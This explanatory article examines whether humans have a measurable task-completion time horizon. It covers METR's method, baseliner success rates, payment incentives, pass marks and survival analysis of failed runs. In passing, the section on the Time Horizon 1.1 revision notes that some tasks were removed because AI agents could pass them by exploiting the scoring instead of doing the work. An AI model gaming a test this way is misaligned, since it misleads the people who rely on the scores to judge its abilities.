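# Whether humans have a measurable task-completion time horizon

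## How a time horizon is calculated, and what it would mean for a person to have one

A time horizon measures what an AI system can do in terms of human working time. It is the length of task that the system completes half the time, where a task's length is how long skilled people typically take to finish it. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, at more of the shorter ones and at fewer of the longer ones. Researchers have mostly applied the measure to software work, and forecasters use it to track how fast AI is improving. The measure is based on human completion times, but nobody ordinarily calculates a horizon for people. Whether people have one, and how long it is, depends first on how the horizon is calculated.

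The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, its researchers Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tried to get around two problems with benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance. A benchmark stops being informative once the best models pass nearly all of it, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Human working time gave the researchers a single unit for very different systems. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of about 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes.

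### From timed people to a fitted curve

The method starts with tasks that a computer can score. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take a person 1 minute to 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. In a 3-second task, a person picks out which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the person writes a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. An eight-hour task involves making a financial backtesting tool run about thirty times faster.

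METR then pays people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. These baseliners are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baseline runs, each one person's attempt at one task, totaling 2,529 hours.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful runs only, where a run succeeds if it reaches the task's target score. If two people finish in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, the length is 3 hours, the square root of 2 × 4.5. A third person who worked for six hours and failed would not change that figure. For 21 HCAST tasks, the researchers estimated the times themselves instead of measuring them. They also assigned every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours, and counted a run as a success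 if it matched the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

These choices change the result noticeably. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the AI horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in task lengths as large as the typical spread between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of AI horizons is much less sensitive to these choices, changing by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

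A task's position on the scale also depends on whose time is measured. Baseliners have not worked on the project before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

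Next come the AI agents. An agent here is a model together with a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task (METR now does six runs) and marked every run as a success or a failure. They then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

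$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = b\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the agent completes the task, and $t$ is the task's length, which comes from the human times. The agent's 50% time horizon is $h$, in the same units as $t$, and $b$ is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. The logit of $p$, also called the log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. It is zero when success and failure are equally likely, positive when success is more likely, and negative when failure is more likely.

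When a task's length equals the agent's horizon ($t = h$), the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, which is why $h$ is called the horizon. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the log-odds of success by $b$. If $b$ is large, the agent is reliable on tasks up to somewhere near its horizon, and its success rate falls quickly beyond that. A small $b$ means a more gradual decline, so the agent often fails short tasks but still completes some long ones.

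The formula depends only on the ratio of $h$ to $t$, so it assumes that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is the same size as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both are a factor of ten. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A straight line is still a usable approximation of the relationship for AI, but a curve for people might not flatten in the same place.

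### A worked example

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 that newer models have long overtaken, is a convenient example because its time horizons at both 50% and 80% success are public. METR's results, relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

The 50% horizon is $h$ = 137 minutes. The slope $b$ comes from comparing it with the 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which is shorter by a factor of 137/25 = 5.48, or 2.45 doublings. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing 1.386 by 2.45 gives $b$ ≈ 0.565, so every doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%.

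With both numbers in hand, the formula gives a prediction for any length:

| Task length | Doublings from the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 2.45 shorter | 80% |
| 1 hour | 1.19 shorter | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 1.81 longer | 26% |

The 80% horizon is the 50% horizon, $h$, divided by $2^{1.386/b}$, where $b$ is the slope of the fitted curve. Because both horizons come from the same curve, a poor fit at the short end will distort the 80% figure. Across the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

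The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about chance differences between runs. A human success rate of 50% could also come from tasks that some people always complete and others never do.

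METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to The Information's account of the update, as relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

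That top end of the scale is much less certain than the middle. The human time for such long tasks is often a guess at how long a person would need, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The older suite was already running out of long tasks by the spring. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

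### Length, budget and running time

A time horizon is a task length, and it is easy to confuse with two other amounts of time. Readers often take it to mean how long an AI system can work on its own, but METR rejects that reading.

A task's length is the time that people who succeed at it typically need, and it stays the same whichever agent attempts the task.

A time budget is the number of hours that the organiser of a test allows a person or an agent to spend on a task. METR limits both the time and the tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) that an agent may use, and checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. A larger budget might well raise an agent's success rate, and so its horizon, but the task's labelled length would stay the same.

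Running time is how long an attempt lasts. METR doesn't publish running times for AI agents, because they vary a lot with the company hosting the model and the exact set-up. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. They tend to take fewer actions, often writing a piece of code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. A model with a horizon of one working week may therefore finish a week-long task in well under a week.

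In the earlier example, one person finished the three-hour task in 2 hours and another in 4.5. If both had a budget of eight hours and an AI agent later solved the task in 20 minutes, the task's length would still be three hours. The formula uses only this length as $t$, not the budget or any of the three running times.

In METR's sense, the parts of a long task also depend on one another, as when someone debugs a complicated system and each repair exposes a fault that only makes sense in light of what they have already tried. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

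### Three things "the human horizon" could mean

A person's time horizon can be defined in at least three ways, and each gives a different result.

One meaning, the half-success meaning, is the task length at which people's predicted success rate is 50%. It is calculated exactly as for an AI agent, by fitting the same curve to all their attempts, successful or not. Here $h$ and $b$ describe a group of people rather than a model. Each task's length $t$ still comes from the people who succeeded, so the same group can both set the task lengths and be measured against them. For METR's baseliners, this horizon is about 1.5 hours.

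Another is the hours-given meaning, on which a person's horizon is the time they have, so someone with eight hours has an eight-hour horizon. This is close to how the AI researcher Richard Ngo used time in a 2023 essay, which Kwa and colleagues credit with the idea of expressing AI capabilities in terms of human time. Ngo's "1-month AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) is a system that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month of working time for the task, which Kwa and colleagues take as 167 hours. This definition compares the system with what people achieve in that time and doesn't use a human success rate.

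Another possible meaning is that the human time horizon has no limit. A task counts as ten hours long because somebody finished it in about that time, or because an expert judged that somebody could. There are therefore people who can do the work at every length on the scale, and $h$ in the formula would have no finite value. Kwa and colleagues allow for something similar in machines when they write that a future AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon", though they don't extend the remark to people.

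One experiment can give all three answers. Imagine twenty engineers who each get up to eight hours per task on a suite of tasks ranging from ten minutes to eight hours in length. At least one engineer finishes each task, but the group's success rate drops as the tasks get longer and passes 50% at three hours. Their horizon is three hours under the half-success meaning and eight hours under the hours-given meaning. Under the no-limit meaning it has no upper end, because each task's length was calculated using the time of an engineer who completed it.

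## What happened when experts attempted the test tasks

METR paid people to attempt its tasks so it could establish how long each one takes, not how often people fail. But it also recorded their failures, so the 2025 study is an experiment on people as well as on AI systems.

### The people and the rules

Kwa and colleagues hired outside contractors to attempt the HCAST tasks, which are software tasks that take a minute or more. Most had attended a university ranked in the world's top 100, and those hired for software engineering had more experience than those hired for machine learning or cybersecurity. They worked in Vivaria, the platform METR also used to run its AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio and reviewed the recordings by hand to catch cheating. Contractors earned one bonus for reaching a task's target score and another for being faster than the others who attempted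 it.

The contractors should have been able to solve most of these tasks, since METR had not tried to make them as hard as possible and expected that people with a few years' experience in the right field could solve most of them. Very few tasks penalize a single mistake, other than submitting an answer too early. METR designed them this way partly because tasks with stricter penalties would have made the human runs more expensive.

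RE-Bench, the set of seven machine-learning research problems, drew on the same pool of people but had no target score. Each person was told to get the best result they could in eight hours. In one task they wrote fast graphics-processor code for a large calculation, and in another they repaired a language model whose internal word representations were in the wrong order. They could use AI tools, so Kwa and colleagues warn that the human scores may be higher than they would have been without those tools.

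METR had its own employees do the tasks that take under a minute, which it calls software atomic actions (SWAA). The usual set-up adds from a few seconds to tens of seconds to each measurement, too much for a task that takes two seconds, so METR built a web app that stopped the clock as soon as the person chose an answer. A typical question lists four files and asks which one probably contains a password. METR collected four runs per multiple-choice question, allowing a single try in each, and three per fill-in-the-blank question, where people could keep trying until they got the answer or decided to skip it.

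### The results

| Task set | Who attempted it | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (under a minute) | METR employees | 249 | 236 | 95% |
| HCAST and RE-Bench together | Outside contractors | 558 | 286 | 51% |
| HCAST alone, on the likeliest reading of the appendix | Outside contractors | about 460 | 286 | 62% |

The short tasks took almost no time, so nearly all of the study's 2,529 hours went into the 558 longer runs, which averaged about four and a half hours each.

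The last two rows have the same number of successes but different totals, and Kwa and colleagues don't explain why. The main text reports 286 successes in 558 runs across the two longer sets, HCAST and RE-Bench. The appendix reports 286 successes from "approximately 460 total attempts", under a heading that covers only HCAST. The other hundred or so runs probably came from RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach, so METR may not have marked any of those runs as successes. If so, the contractors succeeded in about 62% of their HCAST attempts, and the 51% is lower only because it includes runs that could not have counted as successes.

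Even 62% could be slightly too low. Besides failed attempts, Kwa and colleagues removed attempts at tasks outside the study and attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools before arriving at 286. They don't make clear whether the 460 includes any of these other attempts. If it does, there were fewer than 174 (460 − 286) real failures.

The researchers also watched 50 of the recordings to see how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. People also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up or recalling things they broadly knew already, such as how to set up port forwarding (a way of routing network traffic). So part of the measured length of a short task is fixed overhead that has little to do with how hard the task is.

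### A human horizon of about 1.5 hours

Success rates were lowest on the longest tasks, often below 50%. The baseliners' horizon was 1.5 hours, but Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight because METR was willing to pay for up to eight hours of work on each task.

Human completion times are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and for such times the geometric mean is also the median. If a task's geometric mean time is eight hours and everyone who attempts it would eventually finish, about half of them would need more than eight hours. An eight-hour limit would therefore produce a 50% success rate and an eight-hour horizon.

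Slow workers running out of paid hours can't account for many of the failures behind a 1.5-hour horizon. People attempting a 1.5-hour task had more than five times as long as it typically takes, yet they had only an even chance of success. Some failures could be due to basing task lengths only on successful runs, since a task labeled 1.5 hours might take the average contractor much longer. Kwa and colleagues mostly blame METR's payment scheme, which gave people a reason to drop a slow task and move on.

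The estimate of the human horizon has also changed. When METR announced the study in March 2025, Elizabeth Barnes, its founder and one of the paper's authors, put it at around one hour, while the paper gives 1.5 hours. METR doesn't claim either number as a finding. It had set out to collect successful runs with good timings, and would have needed different incentives to measure human success fairly. Kwa and colleagues call the 1.5-hour figure "artificially low" and caution that it isn't directly comparable to the horizons of AI models.

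They also point out that, taken literally, this would mean the best models would overtake people in under seven months. By the paper's own numbers, that had already happened, since it estimates o3's time horizon at about 110 minutes. The success rates reliably record the results of several hundred paid attempts, but it is much less certain that they measure what the same people could have done if they had cared only about finishing.

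### How the choice of tasks and pass marks affects the human curve

METR's choice of tasks also affected the human success rates. METR wrote 71 very short tasks, then dropped the five that more than one baseliner had failed. This was a sensible way to remove bad questions, since a two-second question that several professionals get wrong is probably ambiguous. But it also guaranteed a success rate of at least about 73% on the 249 runs, because no remaining task could have more than one failure.

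The five dropped tasks must have had at least ten failures between them. If METR had collected three or four runs on each, as it did for the others, including them would lower the success rate from 95% to 91% at most. The curve uses the odds of success, which would fall from about 18 to 1 to about 11 to 1. The left-hand end of a human success curve therefore depends quite a lot on the rule for excluding tasks.

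Across the whole suite, METR kept a task only if a person had completed it at least once, which showed that the instructions were sufficient and the task was possible. Many of those completions came from METR's own staff or from people working under looser conditions, and Kwa and colleagues leave them out of the human success figures. A task could therefore stay in the suite without a successful baseline run, as the 21 HCAST tasks with estimated lengths did.

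The rule is reasonable for testing AI, because a task that nobody can do has no human completion time. But when the suite is used to measure people, the rule leaves out the hardest problems. Engineers and researchers sometimes take on problems that turn out to be impossible, or that nobody they know could solve. People would succeed less often on a suite with a realistic share of such problems than they did on METR's tasks, which somebody had already shown to be doable.

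A task's measured length and difficulty also depend on its pass mark. Many HCAST tasks are either right or wrong, but others have a continuous score, and METR chose the pass marks for those by hand. The eight-hour backtesting task, for example, has a target of a thirtyfold speed-up. If ten engineers attempted it and four reached that speed, the human success rate would be 40%, and the task's length would come from the times of those four. If the target were a tenfold speed-up, perhaps eight of the ten would reach it, and they would get there sooner. The task would then be both shorter and easier, even though the engineers and the code were the same. A horizon calculated from many such tasks therefore partly reflects how ambitious the targets were.

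On RE-Bench, the pass mark was the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours, so roughly half of them were bound to fall short. The share who pass can be well below half if a few outstanding results pull the average up. For example, if five people scored 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.6, the average would be 0.6 and only one of them would pass. A more skilled group would pass at about the same rate, because its higher scores would raise the mark. Every RE-Bench task has a length of eight hours, so including these runs in a human curve adds a group of results near 50% at eight hours, however skilled the people are. If METR had used the same kind of pass mark for every task, people would succeed about half the time at every length, and their curve would be flat.

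The mark is useful for judging AI systems, because a system that passes it has matched a typical expert who had a full working day. But it can't also measure how often experts succeed.

ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger baseliners, but could not test this without more data from METR. If so, the human curve would combine weaker people's results on easy tasks with stronger people's results on hard ones. It would fall more gently than the curve of any one person who attempted every task, and the human horizon would look longer than a typical contractor's.

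A small side experiment illustrates how much a human result can depend on the grading. The maintainers of METR's own code, who were much faster than outside contractors at fixing it, also graded the contractors' fixes by hand. One fix got full marks. Another, for a different issue, took a contractor 113 minutes and scored 0.25 out of 1, which on the maintainers' scale meant it needed minor changes before it could be added to the code. An employer might well accept that fix and ask for the changes, but if passing requires code that is ready to use, it fails just as an empty submission would.

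### Human data in the 2026 suites

AI systems improved so quickly that METR soon needed more long tasks. In a revision called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST, removed 15 and changed 53. For 26 of the changed tasks, it revised the human time. Most of the removals and changes dealt with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring, or tasks that an AI agent could pass by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work.

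The number of tasks with a length of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The number of those with measured human times went down:

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Share of long tasks with measured times | 43% | 16% |

The lengths of the other 26 long tasks are estimates. When METR has no reliable human times, it asks experts how long the work would take or uses times from quality-assurance tests, in which somebody works through a task to check that it functions. In the original study, the researchers also looked at the lengths of similar tasks that people had completed.

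Cotra, who works at METR, counts 19 tasks in the suite that take people longer than eight hours. The Time Horizon 1.1 announcement reports 31, but that figure includes tasks of exactly eight hours, and the RE-Bench tasks would account for part of the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of Cotra's 19 tasks at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Most of the 19 have no human success rate for comparison, because at most five of them can have measured human times.

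Estimated task lengths are a smaller problem for AI horizons than for human ones. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including the estimated ones, widened the confidence intervals of the AI horizons by only 14%. An AI agent can attempt a task whether its length was measured or estimated, and its successes and failures can then be recorded. A human success curve also needs attempts by people, because an expert's estimate that a task would take 20 hours gives the task a position on the horizontal axis but doesn't show how many people would finish it.

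Above eight hours, a human curve based on Time Horizon 1.1 would depend on five tasks. If each task had four runs and ten of the 20 attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 28% to 72%, assuming the attempts were independent. Attempts at the same task are not independent, because a badly worded instruction or an unusually hard step affects all of them. The long tasks may also be similar to one another. In a note on its statistical model, METR (2026) groups the suite's tasks into about 80 families, some with a single task and others with as many as 20 similar ones.

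The announcement of Time Horizon 1.1 did not include a new human horizon. A new estimate would probably have differed from 1.5 hours even if people performed just as before, because the AI horizons changed considerably when the suite changed. GPT-5's horizon rose from about 2.3 hours to 3.6 hours, and a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 minutes. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the different tasks and random variation between runs, and less to the new testing software.

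The November 2026 suite, which Kinniment and colleagues introduced, goes further in the same direction, with much longer tasks and mostly estimated times. Faisal reports that it also has some open-ended tasks that a computer can't score. In one of them, AI models designed tests of AI systems for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff judged that none of the designs were good enough.

The human success rate on that task is hard to estimate. A design succeeds if METR's staff would actually use it, and experienced researchers presumably have plenty of their own ideas rejected too. To measure the rate, METR would have to pay outside experts to attempt the same assignment and have its staff grade the results without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. People have a clearer lead on another judgment task, scoring philosophical arguments, where Faisal reports that the models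 did worse than humans. But that result compares quality and doesn't place people on a scale of task lengths.

### What longer baselines would cost

The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26. Even the expanded suite was running out of long enough tasks, so METR concluded that it had to build much longer ones. Two baseline runs on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time, more than all the human runs in the 2025 study combined. That time would easily cost more than a million dollars, on top of the expense of writing the tasks.

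Timing the tasks would take that long if every run succeeded. If only half did, METR would need about four attempts per task to get two usable times, which would take up to 6,400 hours if people who fail work as long as people who succeed.

Measuring a human horizon at this length would take even more time. A 32-hour limit on a 32-hour task would cut off about half of the people who would otherwise finish, so the limit has to be well above the typical time. With a limit of 80 hours and four people per task, fifty tasks could take up to 16,000 hours, and each attempt could last two working weeks. METR would also have to keep people from leaving partway through, which it did not manage to do on tasks that took a day or less.

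## Why people failed, and how failed attempts should be counted

METR ignores failed runs when it calculates a task's length, whether the baseliner left after an hour or submitted a faulty program after seven, but it counts them in the human success rate. Whether this treatment is reasonable depends on why each person failed. Some failures are evidence that a task is hard, while others mostly reflect who attempted it or how METR paid them.

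### How people fail

In the simplest kind of failure, a person submits a result that falls short of the target score, as an AI agent might. Even then, the person may not have tried very hard. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged quick guesses, and a wrong guess after ten minutes is weak evidence about what the same person could have done in three hours.

Some people failed because they didn't know enough about the subject. The HCAST tasks cover cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning, and someone with five years' experience in one of these may be a beginner in another. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a September 2025 podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein describes a task about MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short fingerprint. The task is to find two inputs that produce the same fingerprint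 in a modified version of the algorithm. Published attacks exist, but the person has to know which ones are relevant and how to adapt them. A good programmer without that background might work for days without making progress.

Others run out of time. METR paid for up to eight hours per task, so someone who needed ten hours would fail even if the work was going well.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that baseliners who gave up for no clear reason may have been interrupted or bored. An interruption has nothing to do with the task, but boredom is harder to classify, because many long jobs are tedious and a good worker finishes them anyway.

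Finally, some people drop a task because they think another would pay better. METR's staff often saw baseliners realize that a task would take too long and leave it to try to earn speed bonuses on others.

Nobody has published a count of how many failures belong to each kind. Kwa and colleagues write only that "a substantial fraction" seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI models.

### Why quitting paid

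If the contractors' hourly pay was the same on every task, only the bonuses for success and speed gave them a reason to prefer one task to another. A person who wants to earn as much as possible should then stay only if

$$\frac{pB}{r} > w$$

Here $p$ is the chance of finishing, $B$ is the bonus, $r$ is the number of hours still needed, and $w$ is the bonus money the person could expect to earn per hour on other tasks.

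Suppose the bonus is $200 and a contractor is two hours into a task. She thinks she needs six more hours and has an 80% chance of succeeding, so staying is worth about $27 an hour. A new task with the same bonus would take her four hours, with a 70% chance of success, which is worth $35 an hour. She should leave, even though she would probably have finished. A colleague who is also two hours in and has the same 80% chance, but needs only two more hours, should stay, because his remaining time is worth $80 an hour. A wild guess that takes ten minutes and has a 10% chance of being right is worth even more, at $120 an hour.

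These amounts are invented, but the incentive doesn't depend on the exact figures. The speed bonus strengthens the incentive, because a slow worker has probably lost the bonus on the current task but could still earn one on the next.

The scheme suited METR's purpose reasonably well, because a person who struggles for six more hours and then fails costs a lot of money and provides no usable completion time. But it meant that the people who quit were disproportionately those who would have needed the longest, so their failures are hard to correct for.

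### Whether METR excuses people for failures it counts against models

Kwa and colleagues say METR left out failed runs because using them properly would require knowing how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent on it, which would take many more attempts. Fithian puts the typical number of attempts at about four per task. If 30% of people can do a task, there is a 24% chance that all four attempts will fail. For 29% of the tasks in the expanded suite, human times were missing or invalid, for example because too few people had succeeded.

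METR also wanted, on principle, to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to models, such as being called away to a meeting. Its tasks are supposed to measure how long the work takes someone who knows the field. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) repeated that baseliners often failed for irrelevant reasons.

Models also give up on tasks. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed AI runs and sorted them by cause. They classed 8 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 as premature abandonment, and 16 of 32 by OpenAI's o1. This doesn't show that o1 was more inclined to quit, because it was failing on harder tasks. METR counted all of these runs as failures.

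Leaving out abandoned attempts would make a model's horizon much longer. If half of its failures at every task length were abandonments, excluding them would double its odds of success. With a slope of 0.6, which is typical of the models in the 2025 study, its horizon would become about 2.2 times as long. Nobody proposes scoring models this way, since an agent that gives up halfway is not much use.

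METR restarts a model's run when METR's own infrastructure breaks, and before the main test it adjusts the agent's software on a separate set of tasks to remove what it calls "spurious failures". These allowances are fair equivalents of ignoring a person's interrupted run, but METR makes no such allowance for a model that stops trying.

METR's rule also excludes more runs than its argument justifies. It leaves out every failed run when calculating a task's length, including those of people who worked carefully and got the wrong answer. Kwa and colleagues accept that this makes task lengths too short and so understates what models can do, especially on long tasks. They add that the problem is worse if people fail for reasons that also affect models, such as a task requiring some guessing.

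METR's position is strongest when people fail because they lack expertise. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein for AXRP, objected that timing only successful people can make hard tasks look easy. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation might take about as long for someone who knows how, although far fewer people do. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out as far as possible. Models already have a great deal of knowledge, and he thinks task length may reflect something closer to the number of steps a task requires.

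That is a sensible way to define a task's length, but it doesn't work as well for a human horizon. If METR ignored every failure caused by missing expertise, it would measure a team that has the right specialist for every task. No single engineer would do as well across cybersecurity, machine learning and everything else in the suite.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that comparing models with the flawed human success rates is still better than holding them to a fixed success rate on long tasks, where people often fail too. The result depends heavily on how much the pay scheme affected people's performance, though. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* calculates the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5 and METR's baseliners succeed equally often. That length is 444 billion minutes if the baseliners' results are taken at face value, but 35.9 minutes if better-paid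 people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks.

### How patience changes both length and success rate

Suppose ten people attempt the same task. Three finish in 4 hours, and the other seven quit after 1 hour. METR would give the task a length of 4 hours, and the human success rate would be 30%.

Now suppose the seven had stayed and each had finished in 12 hours. The length would be the geometric mean of all ten times:

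$$(4^3 \times 12^7)^{1/10} \approx 8.6 \text{ hours}$$

The success rate would be 100%. The people, their ability and the task are the same in both cases, but the result has moved up and to the right on a graph of success against task length.

This change affects the human horizon by raising both people's success rate and the task's labeled length. In the original version, people fail most of the time on a task labeled 4 hours, which suggests a horizon below 4 hours. In the patient version, they always succeed on a task labeled 8.6 hours. The change also affects AI horizons. If other tasks behaved the same way, an agent that succeeds on half of its attempts at this task would appear to have a 4-hour horizon under the original version and an 8.6-hour horizon under the patient version.

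The original results can't show how long the seven who failed would have taken. If they had needed 6 hours each, the task's length would have been 5.3 hours, and if they had needed 24 hours each, it would have been 14 hours. They might also never have finished. In that case, it would be fair to say that the task takes 4 hours for people who can do it, and that 30% can.

An eight-hour limit would also hide the difference. If the seven had kept working until METR stopped paying them, the task would still have a length of 4 hours and a success rate of 30%. Only the hours of paid work would change, rising from 19 to 68.

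### Censored runs

Statisticians call a run censored when it ends before its outcome is known. Someone who stops after an hour without finishing has shown only that they need more than an hour. Survival analysis is a set of methods for using such lower bounds. It is common in medical research, where some patients are still alive when a study ends.

Rein and METR's January note both mention an alternative to dropping failed runs, which is to treat a failure after some number of hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that. METR says this would increase the measured lengths. Rein thinks failures by reasonably qualified people are informative about a task's difficulty, but that METR would need more people per task to use them well.

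The method looks for the distribution of completion times that makes the results most probable, which means maximizing

$$L = \prod_{\text{finished}} f(t_i) \prod_{\text{censored}} S(c_j)$$

In the likelihood, each person who finished contributes $f(t_i)$, the probability density at their completion time $t_i$. Each person who stopped early, at time $c_j$, contributes $S(c_j)$, the probability of needing longer than $c_j$.

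This can be tried on the ten-person example. Assume that completion times are log-normal and that one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 2.3, roughly the spread between people that ErnestScribbler found in METR's data. The estimated length is then:

| What the other seven do | Success rate | Length from successful runs | Length from survival analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quit after 1 hour | 30% | 4 hours | 4.6 hours |
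| Stop at an 8-hour limit | 30% | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Finish in 12 hours | 100% | 8.6 hours | 8.6 hours |

When the seven hit the 8-hour limit, survival analysis correctly shows that the task is much longer than 4 hours. Its estimate exceeds the 8.6 hours they would have produced by finishing, because it allows for some of them needing far more than 12 hours. When they quit after 1 hour, their unfinished runs barely change the estimate. About 95% of people would still be working on a 4-hour task after an hour, so seven unfinished runs at that point are not surprising.

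The method uses only the time when each person stopped, so it assumes that people who quit after an hour had the same prospects as those who kept working. That is reasonable if a power cut ended their runs, but wrong if they spent the hour discovering that they were on course for 12 hours. Statisticians call the second case informative censoring. For example, if patients drop out of a drug trial because they are getting worse, the results from those who remain make the drug look better than it is.

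METR's payment scheme rewarded people for quitting when they expected a task to take a long time, so survival analysis would usually correct the task lengths in the right direction but not far enough.

The calculation above assumes that everyone would eventually finish. That may not hold for people who gave wrong answers or lacked expertise, since someone who doesn't know the relevant mathematics might never finish. Treating that person as merely slow could overestimate how long the task takes the experts whose time METR wants to measure. Some survival models allow for a share of people who never finish, but with four attempts per task it would be very hard to tell people who are slow from people who would never finish.

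Better records would help more than better statistics. METR could ask people who quit how much longer they thought they needed, or offer a randomly chosen half of its baseliners a large bonus for finishing and no bonus for speed. If that half succeeded much more often than the others on long tasks, the difference would measure how many failures were due to pay.

### The November 2026 reanalysis

In a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler tried to measure how much the treatment of human times matters across the whole suite. METR's standard analysis treats each task's length as an exact number. ErnestScribbler treated it as an estimate that could be wrong, because some attempts failed, most tasks had only a few attempts, and some lengths were rough figures. ErnestScribbler then calculated how this uncertainty affects the AI horizons and their doubling time.

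Counting failed attempts raises time horizons by 28–47%, which would take a model with a horizon of 3.6 hours, such as GPT-5, to between 4.6 and 5.3 hours. METR had predicted that horizons would rise.

The size of the correction is also plausible. If the contractors failed 38% of their HCAST attempts, and those who failed would have needed $k$ times as long as those who succeeded, task lengths would rise by a factor of about $k^{0.38}$. An increase of 28–47% then implies that people who failed would have taken about two to three times as long ($k$ between 1.9 and 2.8). If most of them quit because they were much further from finishing than that, the true correction would be larger.

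The factor of 2.3 concerns a separate possibility, that METR's baseliners are consistently faster or slower than the people they are supposed to represent. An AI horizon is a task length, so if every task took people 2.3 times as long, every AI horizon would also be 2.3 times as long. This effect is much larger than that of counting the failures, so time horizons are more sensitive to whom METR hires than to how it counts the people who give up.

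The same spread shows how much selective quitting could distort the human horizon. Suppose everyone could finish a task, with a typical time of 3 hours, but the slower half always quit. With a spread of 2.3, the people who finished would have a geometric mean time of about 1.5 hours. METR would then record a 1.5-hour task with a 50% success rate, which matches the human horizon it reported, even though everyone was able to do a 3-hour task. Quitting alone could therefore produce a number like METR's, though this doesn't prove that it explains the result.

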